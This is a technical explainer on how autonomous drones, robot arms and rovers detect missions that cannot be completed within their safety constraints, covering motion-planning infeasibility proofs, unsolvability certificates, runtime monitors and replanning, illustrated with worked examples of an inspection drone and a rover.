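# When an autonomous system's mission conflicts with its safety constraints: detecting infeasible goals, replanning and asking a human

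## How a mission comes to conflict with a safety constraint

Drones, mobile robots, spacecraft and driverless cars all have a mission goal, something they have been told to achieve, such as reaching a place, photographing a site or replacing a failed part. They also have safety constraints, which are limits that every acceptable plan must respect, such as a no-go zone or an energy reserve. Usually some plan satisfies both, but occasionally none does. The only road may be closed, the battery may be too small for the list of stops, or the only repair that would restore power may need permission that has not come. The system's builders must decide in advance what it will do in these cases instead of carrying out its instructions.

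An operator rarely sees the conflict itself. They see a planner that returns nothing or a vehicle standing still, and several unrelated faults produce the same symptoms. Telling the causes apart requires some understanding of what a planner does.

### What a planner works with

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a desired one. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for the textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, gives the standard formal model. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A and a prediction function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. If the action is impossible in that state, γ(s, a) has no value. For example, a robot already carrying a container cannot pick up another. A plan is a list of actions, and it solves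 the problem if taking them in order from the start state ends in one of the goal states. The planner relies on the model's predictions, which may not match what happens when the system acts.

A goal defined only by its end states cannot express a no-go zone, because avoiding a zone is a constraint that has to hold in every state along the way. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a book to a sofa: reaching the sofa while avoiding some region is a different requirement from just ending up there. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added such conditions to PDDL, the input language that many planners share, so that a user can require something "always" or "at most once" over the whole course of a plan. They noted that some of these are "safety conditions, or operating conditions, that are not physical limitations".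 A drone, for example, is physically able to fly into a closed zone even when a safety constraint forbids it.

Gerevini and Long also gave planners a way to handle preferences, which a plan should satisfy if it can. A preference may go unmet because meeting it would require too much or because it conflicts with something else. Each preference carries a numerical penalty, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total. If a builder writes a safety constraint as a preference, even with an enormous penalty, the planner will violate it in some situation where doing so gives the lowest total. *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) separates safety constraints from preferences in a planner for a drone that works close to people. Before take-off, the planner enforces comfort, ergonomics and timing along with safety. If a disturbance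 forces it to replan in the air, it enforces only the safety-critical conditions, with a minimum margin, and otherwise stays as close as it can to the original plan.

A goal is infeasible when no plan can reach it without breaking a safety constraint. Infeasibility depends on the start state, the available actions and the constraints, so changing any of them can change whether a goal is feasible. *Making Infeasible Tasks Feasible* (2026), for example, describes planning for robots that can move objects to reconnect an environment divided by obstacles. These additional actions can make a previously unreachable destination reachable.

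An automated system is also limited by its operational design domain (ODD), the set of place, weather, road and traffic conditions in which engineers designed it to work. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides a taxonomy for describing the ODD and distinguishes it from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will be deployed. No written ODD will cover everything that occurs there, so ISO wants the boundary defined objectively and a fallback manoeuvre ready for when the vehicle crosses it. In practice, this means monitoring conditions during the trip. The term has spread beyond cars. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes it central to its draft guidelines for certifying AI in aircraft, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). The ODD matters for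 planning because the planner's model was built for those conditions. In winds stronger than the designers allowed for, the model's estimates of the energy each leg will use are unreliable, so a plan that appears to respect the reserve may not.

### An inspection drone with four sites

In an invented example, a drone has to photograph four sites, A, B, C and D, in one flight. It starts with 100 units of energy and must land back at base with at least 20, so it can use up to 80. Flying from base to A, B or D uses 20 units, and flying between any two of those sites uses 35. Taking a photograph uses no energy. Site C lies inside a zone that is closed today, and the drone can photograph it only from inside that zone.

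No plan completes this mission, for two separate reasons.

One conflict comes from location. The drone can't visit C without entering the closed zone, even with an unlimited battery and no other sites to visit. The other conflict comes from energy. Visiting any one of A, B and D and returning uses 40 units. Visiting any two uses 20 + 35 + 20 = 75, so the drone lands with 25. Visiting all three would use 20 + 35 + 35 + 20 = 110, more than the 100 it starts with, so the energy conflict arises only when the mission includes all three.

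Fixing one conflict doesn't fix the other. If the authorities reopen the zone, visiting A, B and D still takes 110 units of energy when only 80 are available. With a battery of 130 units, the drone could visit all three and keep its reserve, but C would still be off limits. With neither change, the mission is feasible only if someone drops both C and one of the other three. If a planner reports only "no plan", the operator learns none of this. Reporting only the first conflict found is not much better, because the operator removes C, resubmits the mission and gets a second refusal.

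Waiving the reserve would be pointless. After the third site the drone has 10 units left and needs 20 to get home, so even if an operator authorised it to land empty, it would come down in a field halfway back. Visiting any two of A, B and D uses the same energy, so choosing which one to leave out requires a preference or a person to decide.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

The four-site mission has no safe plan, so more computing time will not help. Either the goal must change, the drone must wait until the zone reopens, or somebody with authority over the constraint must change it. Before acting on that conclusion, the system needs stronger evidence than a failed search for a plan. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for a simulated rover that repairs equipment at an uncrewed lunar base. It describes an ordinary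 halt as showing only that the pre-written procedures have run out. The rover's controller can instead end in a "certified hold", which names the blocked action and includes a proof that no policy acting only on verified knowledge could carry it out in the rest of the mission. The proof assumes that the sensors are accurate and covers only that action, so the mission may still be achievable another way.

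A planner may also return nothing even though a safe plan exists, because the search has not found it. Suppose the only way to site D leads through a narrow gap between two buildings. Many motion planners sample positions at random and connect those they can join without a collision, and few samples will fall in the gap. The usual guarantee for these planners is probabilistic completeness, which the review *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2023) defines as finding a solution, if one exists, as time goes to infinity. This guarantee tends to come with conditions. The proof in *Making Infeasible Tasks Feasible*, for example, requires a plan with some clearance, meaning one that stays feasible when every step shifts slightly. Failing to find a plan in any finite time therefore doesn't prove that none exists, and where there is no path the planner keeps sampling. According to *Learning Motion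 Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments* (2026), systems often conclude that a motion is infeasible when a timer runs out, which can take several minutes.

A timeout is weak evidence that no route exists, because the time limit may have been too short. The right response is to search longer, try a different planner, or look for a proof that no route exists, which is possible for some problems. When planning over discrete actions with finitely many states, a program can in principle check every state, and this works for four sites. In general, though, Nau notes that deciding whether a plan exists can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem description, although typical cases are often far easier than the worst case.

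A plan can also fail because the model behind it is wrong. Suppose a headwind means the leg from A to B uses 42 units instead of 35. The two-site plan now uses 82, and the drone lands with 18 units even though the plan was correct in the model. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated robots that had to find and inspect objects. Every plan the system returned was valid in its model, yet the robots completed only four of five trials on one mission and three of five on the other. In the failed trials, the navigation software had abandoned between 4 and 10 destinations because the robot could not carry out a correct plan from its position. Replanning with the same model is likely to produce the same plan, so the system has to observe what differs and correct the model before it replans. A wrong model can also make a feasible goal appear infeasible. If the zone around C reopened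 at noon and the drone still has the morning's map, its finding that C is infeasible follows correctly from the map but is out of date.

Checking everything before acting would prevent most such surprises, but it would slow the mission. Huang and colleagues measured the delay for a simulated rover whose inventory lists a spare power module that turns out to be unusable. Taking a working module from a live unit permanently damages the connector. They let the rover act on unverified assumptions when it could undo the action, and required it to verify every precondition when it could not. In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensors, the rover took no hazardous actions under this rule, but took one in 7% of trials when it acted on every assumption. A typical run under the rule took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when the rover verified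 before every action.

Finally, a safe plan may have existed at the start and disappeared along the way. The two-site plan has 5 units to spare. If the drone reaches A and then burns 10 units holding for another aircraft, it has 70 left, and if it went on to B and then home it would land with 15, below the reserve. It can no longer visit B safely, but it can still fly straight back and land with 50. If nobody does this calculation until the drone is at B, every way home breaks the reserve, even though no single move was unsafe when the drone made it.

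Checks on immediate safety can miss commands that make a mission impossible to complete. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted region, or take a delay that the remaining budget could not absorb. Monitors that watched only for driving hazards such as collisions detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission in 40 to 48% of runs, about the same as with no monitor. A monitor that predicted several steps ahead and rejected commands that would make the mission impossible raised the completion rate to 73%. In all 30 runs that still failed, the fallback had activated, but it only slowed the car and kept it in its lane. When a plan can no longer succeed, the system needs to replan early for whatever part of the mission it can still complete.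 *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes the same distinction for robot arms, where adjusting the next motion does not help once the current subtask, or the order of subtasks, no longer makes sense.

### Responding, and the two ways to get it wrong

The natural order is to detect the conflict, diagnose which goals and constraints cause it, replan for the goals that are still feasible, stop safely if none are, and ask a human when the choice is a human's to make. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a compact version in which an inspector model checks each proposed action sequence, sends corrected constraints back to the planner, and hands over to a safety fallback after three failed inspections. The order changes when time or energy is short. A drone low on energy should turn for home before it works out why, and the lunar rover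 has to send its question early because a reply takes about five minutes and Earth is about to set.

A system can fail by attempting an infeasible mission or by abandoning it entirely. If the drone sets out for A, B and D, it won't get home, but if it stays on the ground because the four-site mission is infeasible, it takes no photographs when it could have taken two.

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, compared both errors. They simulated five drones on a grid, each with one destination, among ten no-go zones that could jump to new positions. Drones that ignored the zones reached 2 to 3 of the five destinations on average and committed 4 to 6 violations per run. Drones that stopped whenever the next move would break the rule committed none and reached 2 to 2.5. Those that looked for another way round also committed none, and reached 4 to 4.5. Pressing on gained almost nothing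 over giving up, partly because the simulation made a step in a no-go zone use 20 energy points instead of one, and drones ran out. The map also favoured replanning because it always left gaps between the zones, so a detour existed unless a zone landed on the destination itself or the drone ran short of energy. The experiment did not include a mission like the four-site one, where no detour helps.

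A monitor that looks further ahead can still give up too early. Tsai and Hariri also ran their monitor on missions without faults and counted how often it rejected a feasible command. The rate was 1% when the monitor looked one step ahead, 8% at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. The success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs per setting, so the drop at eight steps may well be noise.

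## Proving that no safe route exists

When the safety constraints are obstacles and no-go zones, a program can often prove that no safe route exists. This is easy on a flat map and takes seconds or minutes for a robot arm with four to six joints. Most of these proofs hold only down to some resolution, which the builder has to know. They also don't cover energy, so they can't detect the drone's conflict over sites A, B and D, where every leg is open but the total energy needed is too large.

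### What random sampling can establish

Motion planners work in a robot's configuration space. Each point in this space is one possible position of the robot and its joints, and the space has one dimension for each independent movement. The space for a drone treated as a point has three dimensions, and the space for an arm with two joints has two. If the arm's shoulder is at 40 degrees and its elbow at 110, the whole arm is the single point (40, 110). A post beside the arm becomes the set of all angle pairs at which some part of the arm touches the post, which may be a long curved band. The configurations in which the robot touches an obstacle or enters a no-go zone form the obstacle region, and everything else is free space. A motion is a continuous curve through configuration space, and it is safe if it stays in free space.

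Writing down the obstacle region of a six-joint arm is rarely practical, but a program can easily test a single configuration by placing a model of the arm in that pose and checking for collisions. Sampling planners need only this test. A probabilistic roadmap (PRM) samples random configurations, discards those that collide, links neighbours when the straight motion between them is collision-free, and searches for a chain of links from start to goal. A rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) grows branches from the start towards random configurations until a branch reaches the goal.

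PRM and RRT are both probabilistically complete. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, state this guarantee for "robustly feasible" problems, in which some path to the goal stays at least a fixed distance δ > 0 from the obstacle region. On every such problem, the probability that either planner finds a path approaches one exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The rate depends on the width of the narrowest passage, which nobody knows beforehand.

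The guarantee doesn't apply when no path exists, and a sampling planner then searches endlessly. Yap (2013), in *Soft Subdivision Search in Motion Planning*, calls this the "Halting Problem" of sampling planners and recalls a 2011 talk in which the roboticist Jean-Claude Latombe named it their major open problem.

If a planner places its samples in a regular pattern with no large holes, a roadmap with no chain from start to goal can prove that no path with clearance δ exists. This requires enough samples and a suitable radius for linking neighbours. Tsao, Solovey and Pavone (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets*, worked out how many samples are needed. The number grows at least as fast as (1/δ)^d in d dimensions, so halving the clearance in a six-dimensional space multiplies it by at least 64. For one narrow maze, the minimum was 9.2 billion samples.

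### A proof on a small grid

On a flat map, the proof is simple enough to do by hand. The map below shows the area around site C, divided into square cells 10 metres wide. H is the drone's base, and # marks the cells along the border of the closed zone. The cells inside the border are also closed, but they don't need marking because a drone that can't cross the border can't reach C.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
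.  #  #  #  #  #  .
.  #  .  .  .  #  .
.  #  .  C  .  #  .
.  #  .  .  .  #  .
.  #  #  #  #  #  .
H  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

A flood fill starts at C and repeatedly adds every unmarked cell that shares a side with a cell already in the fill. The first round adds four cells, and the second adds the four corners of the inner square. The third round adds nothing, so the fill ends with nine cells. H is not among them, so no route leads from C to the base, and therefore none leads from the base to C. The fill was certain to end because the map has only 49 cells.

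Now suppose the closed zone is two zones, with a legal corridor 4 metres wide between them that cuts through the east side of the ring. The drone fits through the corridor, but the corridor is narrower than a cell, so the cell it crosses is partly forbidden and partly free. If the program marks a cell as forbidden whenever any part of it is forbidden, it treats the corridor as closed and wrongly reports that C is unreachable. If it tests only the centre of each cell, the result depends on where the corridor lies, and the program may also miss a thin wall that runs between two centres.

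For a "no route" result to hold for the real map, the program should mark a cell as forbidden only when all of it is forbidden, and let the flood pass through every other cell. If the flood still can't reach the base, no continuous path can. But the flood often gets through cells that are only partly open, and the program then has to divide those cells and try again. The cells must be at most 2 metres wide, a fifth of the previous width, to guarantee that a 4-metre corridor running along the grid contains a whole free cell. That means 25 times as many cells on a flat map and 15,625 times as many in six dimensions.

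Yap's own method labels each box of configuration space free, stuck (wholly forbidden) or mixed, and splits the mixed boxes until it finds a path or the remaining ones are smaller than a chosen size ε. Yap calls the resulting guarantee resolution-exactness. For some constant K greater than 1, the planner returns a path if one exists with clearance Kε, and returns "No Path" if no path has a clearance of even ε/K. If the largest clearance any path can achieve is between ε/K and Kε, the planner may return either answer. With ε at 1 metre and K at 2, "No Path" rules out every path with a clearance of at least 2 metres, but a tighter one might exist.

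Critics told Yap that this only replaced a timeout's arbitrary number of seconds with an arbitrary resolution. Yap replied that sensors and actuators are inexact, so a robot can't rely on a path with less clearance than its own error. The reply works if the builder derives ε from the robot's measured error, but not if the builder picks whatever ε the computer can handle in time.

Zhang, Chiang and Yap (2024), in *Theory and Explicit Design of a Path Planner for an SE(3) Robot*, extended the approach to a rigid body that moves and turns freely in three dimensions and so has a six-dimensional configuration space. Yap and Zhang (2025), in *Distortion Bounds of Subdivision Models for SO(3)*, describe the result as the first rigorous, complete and implementable planner for such a body. A drone flying between girders is such a body, but an arm with six joints is not, even though its configuration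 space also has six dimensions.

### The separation lemma

The ring alone proved that no safe route exists, so the flood fill never checked most of the map. The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) state it as a lemma in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*. In plain terms, the lemma is:

Let S be a closed set of configurations that lies entirely in the obstacle region. If every path from the start to the goal, including paths that pass through obstacles, meets S, then no safe path connects them.

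A safe path would stay in free space, and S contains no free configurations, so a safe path would never meet S. But every path from the start to the goal meets S, so no safe path exists between them.

In practice S is a closed surface with one dimension fewer than the space, such as a loop on a flat map, a shell in three dimensions or a five-dimensional surface for an arm with six joints. The proof only has to show that S separates the start from the goal and that all of S is forbidden. Anyone can check it without knowing how a program found S or having a map of the rest of the obstacle region. Showing that all of S is forbidden is harder, because S has infinitely many points and a collision checker tests them one at a time.

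Joints that can turn through a full circle complicate the proof because their configuration space wraps around, like a map whose left and right edges join. A single wall from top to bottom then doesn't separate the start from the goal, since the robot can go round the other way. The two methods described next avoid this problem by assuming that joints have limits.

### Learning a separating surface

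In *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, Li and Dantam (2024) define an infeasibility proof as a function M on configuration space. M must have opposite signs at the start and the goal, and the surface where M(q) = 0 must be closed and lie entirely in the obstacle region. Their program searches for such a function while an ordinary probabilistic roadmap (PRM) planner searches for a path.

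1. *Sample.* The PRM supplies the configurations it has tried. Those it can connect to the start (or to the goal) go into one class, and all the others go into a second class.
2. *Learn.* A support vector machine, a standard classifier, finds a smooth boundary between the two classes. This boundary is the candidate surface M(q) = 0.
3. *Triangulate.* The program fills configuration space with a regular mesh of simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles. Beginning at a few points on the surface, it moves from each mesh edge that the surface crosses to the neighbouring edges that it also crosses. An edge crosses the surface if M is positive at one end and negative at the other.
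4. *Check.* A collision checker tests every crossing point. If all of them are in collision, the program returns the surface as its proof. If some are free, the surface has holes, so those points go back to the PRM as new samples and the program learns a new surface.

If a path exists, the free points may lie on it, and if none exists, they push the next surface deeper into the obstacle region. Li and Dantam call the combination asymptotically complete, meaning that given enough time it returns either a path or a proof that none exists.

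In Li and Dantam's earlier versions, triangulation and collision checking took more than 95% of the running time. The 2024 version runs both on a graphics processor, which tests thousands of points at once, and processes the mesh in batches to fit the available memory. Over 30 trials, it averaged about 8 and 22 seconds on two scenes with five joints, and about 58 seconds on each of two scenes with six. Times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 seconds in the six-joint scene where an arm had to reach into a shelf. Li and Dantam expect stronger processors to make seven joints feasible, but have not tested this.

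The check in the fourth step is weaker than the definition requires. The older versions verified whole pieces of the surface between mesh points. The graphics-processor version tests only the crossing points and relies on the mesh being fine enough that no hole fits between them. Its result is very strong evidence that no safe route exists, but it could miss a narrow enough hole.

The proof also depends on how the robot is modeled. Li and Dantam represent the arm by spheres, but one passage says the spheres enclose the arm and another says they are inscribed in it. Enclosing spheres overstate the arm's size, so a proof that they have no safe route may not hold for the real arm. Inscribed spheres are the right choice here because the real arm hits anything they hit.

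### Tracing the obstacles themselves

A learned surface passes through the obstacle region without showing which obstacles it crosses. An operator who hears that an arm can't reach the shelf will want to know what is in the way. Rath and colleagues identify the obstacles by using the boundary of the obstacle region itself as the separating surface.

Their program begins with a signed distance, which is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle in a given configuration. It is positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. The boundary of the obstacle region is the set of configurations where the signed distance is zero.

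The program traces only part of the boundary. If no safe path exists, every curve from start to goal must cross the obstacle region, including the straight line between them. The program therefore tests 1,000 points along that line and records where the signed distance changes sign. In most of the test scenes, it then shoots rays in random directions from points between these crossings to find more points on the boundary. It follows the boundary outwards from all these boundary points through a mesh, much as Li and Dantam follow their learned surface, until none is left to trace.

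A parity test then shows which side of the surface the start and the goal are on. A ray crosses a closed surface an odd number of times if it starts inside and an even number of times if it starts outside. In the grid example, the surface is the inner edge of the ring. A ray running east from C crosses it once, so C is inside. A ray running east from H along the bottom row crosses it zero times, so H is outside. This proves that C and H are separated.

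Naming the obstacles takes almost no further computation, because each calculation of the signed distance already identifies the nearest obstacle. The program records that obstacle at every boundary point and collects the names. For site C, it would return the closed zone. Someone can remove the listed obstacles and test again until a path appears, but they may remove more than necessary. In a two-joint example, the list contains two round obstacles, although removing either would open a path. Robots that clear their own way, which a later section covers, could start from such a list.

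Rath and colleagues timed the program on five scenes with four joints and three scenes with five joints, and compared it with their re-implementation of Li and Dantam's 2023 method.

| Scene | Joints | Boundary tracing | Learned surface (2023 method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching into a frame, second link blocked | 4 | 5.6 s | 53 s |
| Arm reaching into a frame, third link blocked | 4 | 3.3 s | 31 s |
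| Arm with shoulder and elbow | 4 | 2.6 s | 39 s |
| SCARA-type arm, small obstacle | 4 | 6.8 s | 74 s |
| SCARA-type arm, large obstacle | 4 | 5.4 s | 80 s |
| Arm on a cluttered table | 5 | 82 s | 253 s |
| PackBot arm under a table | 5 | 261 s | 495 s |
| PackBot arm under a higher table | 5 | 254 s | 433 s |

The new program was about ten times as fast with four joints and two to three times as fast with five. Its slowest five-joint case took slightly longer than the "under four minutes" stated in the abstract. The program is probably not the fastest method for five joints, because Li and Dantam's 2024 version took 8 and 22 seconds on similar scenes. Rath and colleagues did not compare against that version. The scenes and graphics cards differ, so this comparison is only rough. Boundary tracing adds the list of obstacles.

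Running time depends on the size of the boundary in configuration space, which is hard to guess from looking at the room. Enlarging the spherical obstacle in front of the SCARA-type arm made the proof faster, because the arm then had a smaller region of free space, with less boundary to trace.

At six joints the program ran out of memory after 10 to 15 rounds of tracing, on a card with 8 gigabytes.

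The verdict is also less reliable when the mesh is coarse. Rath and colleagues tested an obstacle region that they had defined by formula, so they knew the right answer. A mesh size of 0.1 gave the correct result, but at 0.3 the tracing closed a narrow passage and the program declared a feasible problem infeasible. They used 0.1 in all the robot tests. The paper's rule of thumb, which has not yet been proven, gives a largest acceptable size between 0.19 and 0.30 for most of the robots but only 0.101 for the PackBot, which leaves that robot almost no margin.

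The experiments can't show how often such false verdicts occur. The researchers believed every robot scene was infeasible, so the program never had a feasible one to reject. They based this belief on a PRM that had searched for 30 minutes without success. A timeout that long is a reasonable choice for four or five joints when nothing better exists, but the tests still rely on treating a timeout as evidence of infeasibility, which the method is meant to replace.

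### Cheaper proofs from grids, shorter arms and old roadmaps

Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025) returned to the grid in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*, but avoided testing most of its cells. Their program treats every cell as free at first, then tests random cells and marks those that collide. After each batch of at least 100 colliding cells, it divides the free cells into connected regions and stops if the start and the goal are in different ones.

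It also uses the arm's structure. If the second link hits a post when the shoulder is at 40 degrees and the elbow at 110, it will hit the post at those angles whatever the later joints do. For a five-joint arm with 36 steps per joint, that one test rules out 46,656 cells. Filling in the whole grid for one four-joint arm took about 58 minutes, while the incremental version proved infeasibility in under a second. For a five-joint arm reaching into a frame, the time rose from 19 seconds with 10-degree steps to 364 seconds with 5-degree steps.

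Each cell's label comes from a single configuration, so the grid can mark blocked space as free or free space as blocked. Thomas and colleagues show this for a two-link arm that cannot reach its goal. With 10-degree steps, the grid correctly shows no path. With 20-degree steps, the goal appears to be inside an obstacle, and with 30-degree steps, separate free regions merge and the grid wrongly shows a path.

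They recommend steps small enough that no part of the arm moves further in one step than the thickness of the thinnest obstacle or the width of the narrowest gap. A point 1 metre from a joint moves 1 metre per radian, so for an obstacle 10 centimetres thick, steps should be below 0.1 radians, or about 5.7 degrees. In their comparison, the quick method for estimating this limit gave 7.54 degrees where a slower calculation gave 6.97, so the quick method can allow steps that are too large. The rule also doesn't subtract the arm's thickness from the width of the gap, so it can miss a passage that the arm only just fits through.

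An arm's structure also helps with higher dimensions. If the first three links alone can't move from their starting angles to their goal angles, adding more links won't help, because any motion of the full arm includes a motion of the first three. Thomas and colleagues used this to prove infeasibility for arms with six and seven joints in under 50 seconds, working in three dimensions. They knew in advance that the third link was blocked. Finding the right shorter arm automatically remains unsolved.

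This shortcut depends on specifying the goal as a set of joint angles. *Complete Motion Planning using Workspace-Fibered Decomposition for nR-Planar Manipulator* (Rath and Thomas, 2026) proposes a similar test for arms that move in a plane, where the goal is a position for the tip. It declares the problem infeasible if the end of the second link can't reach that position, however many links follow. As stated, the test is wrong, because it would reject some goals that the arm can reach. One of the paper's test arms has links of length 1, 1 and 0.6. In open space it can touch a point 2.3 units from its base, but its first two links reach only 2.

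A robot that works in the same place every day can also learn from earlier searches. Sung and Stone (2023), in *Motion Planning (In)feasibility Detection using a Prior Roadmap*, use past problems to estimate the probability that each link in a roadmap is free. Given a new problem, their program alternates between searching for the path from start to goal that is most likely to be free and searching for the cut that is most likely to be blocked, where a cut is a set of links whose loss would disconnect start from goal. After each search, it checks the links it found for collisions. It stops when it has confirmed that every link in a path is free or that every link in a cut is blocked.

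On a mixture of feasible and infeasible problems, searching for both paths and cuts needed far fewer collision checks than searching for paths alone. When every problem was feasible, searching for paths alone was better. A confirmed cut proves only that the remembered roadmap is disconnected, and a route outside it may still be open. Sung and Stone therefore treat a confirmed cut as a first step, after which the system either adds points to the roadmap or attempts a proof for the continuous space.

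### Choosing between a timeout, a learned predictor and a proof

A timeout is stronger evidence that no path exists when the planner solves more of the feasible problems in time. Suppose one problem in ten is infeasible and the planner solves 95% of the others in time. Out of 1,000 problems, 100 time out because no path exists and 45 because the planner was too slow, so 31% of the timeouts are false alarms. If the planner solves 99.9% of the feasible problems in time, fewer than 1% of the timeouts are false alarms. A builder can measure the planner's success rate on recorded problems with known solutions. The recordings should include narrow passages, since a rate measured on easy problems will be far too optimistic for hard ones.

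A learned predictor is a classifier that estimates from a description or an image of the scene whether a path exists. It is much faster than a search, but there is no limit on how often it can be wrong on scenes unlike its training data. It should therefore be used only to decide what to try first. A task planner choosing among hundreds of possible grasps can start with the promising ones, as long as it tries the rest before reporting that the whole task is impossible.

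A proof is worth computing when the verdict leads to something expensive or hard to undo, such as dropping a site from the mission, calling an operator or asking an authority to open a zone. For drones and wheeled robots that plan in two or three dimensions, a proof takes so little computation that there is hardly a reason to skip it. For robot arms, Thomas and colleagues suggest running the planner and the infeasibility check in parallel and stopping both as soon as either finishes. The system still needs a deadline, because neither may finish in time if the arm has many joints. If the deadline passes, the system should report the problem as undecided rather than infeasible.

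The system should store the proof with its resolution, the age of the map and the obstacles that make up the separating surface. By the separation lemma, the proof stays valid as long as those obstacles stay where they are, even if other obstacles move or new ones appear. The drone has to check site C again when the zone reopens, but not when a crane moves on the other side of the site.

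## Proving that no safe sequence of actions exists

A mission can be infeasible even when every route is open. For example, a rover may need a spare part to make a repair, but the part is in a store that stays shut until the repair is done. To detect this kind of conflict, a program has to reason about facts and actions instead of geometry. It can then prove that no acceptable plan exists. The proof can also account for energy use, so it covers the drone's conflict over sites A, B and D. Such proofs are usually easy to check, but some are too long to write down.

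### The certificate

*Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) defines a planning task by a finite set of facts V, a set of actions A, a start state I and a goal G. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment. Each action o has preconditions, which must be true before the system can take it, add effects, which it makes true, and delete effects, which it makes false. Taking action o in state s gives the state (s \ del(o)) ∪ add(o). A state is a goal state if it contains every fact in G, and a task is unsolvable if it has no plan.

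Suppose a rover has to get into a shed. The door is locked, and the only key is inside.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to door | at base | at door | at base |
| Drive to base | at door | at base | at door |
| Unlock door | at door, has key | door open | |
| Enter | at door, door open | inside | at door |
| Take key | inside | has key | |

At the start only "at base" is true, and the goal is "inside". The rover is heavy enough to ram the door, but a safety constraint forbids that, so ramming is not in the table. If the task is unsolvable, no acceptable plan exists.

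Eriksson and colleagues prove that a task is unsolvable by giving a set of states S that meets three conditions:

1. S contains the start state.
2. S contains no goal state.
3. No action leads out of S. Any action that is possible in a state of S produces another state of S.

The rover begins in S and can never leave it, so it never reaches a goal state. Every unsolvable task has at least one such set, the set of all states the system can reach from the start. S shows that the goal is unreachable, just as a surface separating start from goal does in configuration space.

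For the shed, let S be the set of states in which the door is not open, the rover has no key and the rover is not inside. The start state is in S and no goal state is. Only three actions could lead out of S: unlocking the door, which needs the key; entering, which needs an open door; and taking the key, which needs the rover to be inside. All three preconditions are false throughout S, so the rover can take none of these actions there. Driving back and forth changes none of the three facts, so the rover never leaves S and cannot reach the goal. The check requires examining each action once, without searching for a plan.

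### Why some certificates are too long

A task with n facts has 2ⁿ states. If the rover also has 40 lamps that it can switch on and off, it can reach about 2.2 trillion states without opening the door. A certificate that listed them all would be too large to use, but the description of S stays the same because the lamps don't matter. Planners therefore describe S with a logical formula or a binary decision diagram, which is a compact branching graph for a yes-or-no function. Eriksson and colleagues show that, for suitable formats, the time to check the three conditions grows polynomially with the size of the certificate and the task.

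Some sets have no short description in a given format. Röger (2017) points out in *Towards Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* that several sets may each have a small decision diagram while the diagram for their union is exponentially larger. A better format is unlikely to solve this for every task. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that certificates must be exponentially long in the worst case unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

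Röger proposes building a long proof from small steps, so that different parts of a planner can each contribute sets of states in their own format. The proof labels a state "dead" if the system can't reach it from the start or can't reach the goal from it. If every action in a state leads to a dead state, that state is dead too, and if the start state is dead, the task is unsolvable. One step in Röger's worked example cites two facts about the wrong set, an error that a reader can easily miss but a checking program would reject.

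Certificates also take time to produce. Eriksson and colleagues added them to an existing planner and ran it on 702 unsolvable tasks. With one search method, the planner found 223 tasks unsolvable within 30 minutes each, but only 191 when it also had to write a certificate. A separate checker, given up to four hours for each certificate, confirmed 155 of those. With another method, the figures were 212, 136 and 123. Accepting only checked certificates would have lost 30% of the verdicts with the first method and 42% with the second, though neither the planner nor the checker was highly optimised. The organisers of an earlier planning competition, which did not use certificates, discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from a whole group of problems if it wrongly reported any task in that group as unsolvable.

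### Adding energy and time

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to prove that no plan costs less than a chosen bound. The certificate describes a set of pairs, each made of a state and the cost so far, rather than a set of states. The set must contain the start state at cost zero, no action may lead out of it, and it must not contain a goal state at a cost below the bound. An existing proof checker, VeriPB, can verify all three conditions.

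For the inspection drone the cost is energy. Leave out site C, and let the goal be to have photographed A, B and D and be back at base. The certificate is the set of all situations in which the drone has used at least this much energy:

| Sites photographed | Drone at a site | Drone at base |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 55 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 110 |

The start is in the set, because the drone is at base and has used no energy. No flight leads out of the set. For example, a drone at its second site has used at least 55 units, and flying on to the third uses 35 more, for a total of at least 90. Going via base uses at least 75 + 20 = 95. The goal, the bottom right entry, needs at least 110 units, but the drone may use only 80. Anyone can check these seven numbers by hand. The proof would fail if the drone could change its battery at base, because the energy used could then fall.

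Proving that no plan exists is harder when actions take time, because they can overlap. In one of Wang and Abdulaziz's examples, someone has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar by the light of one match. The match burns for 5 seconds and each fuse takes 2 seconds to mend. Only one hand is free, so the fuses have to be mended one at a time, which takes 6 seconds, and no plan exists. A person sees this at once, but a program that explores possible schedules may have to try the fuses in every order.

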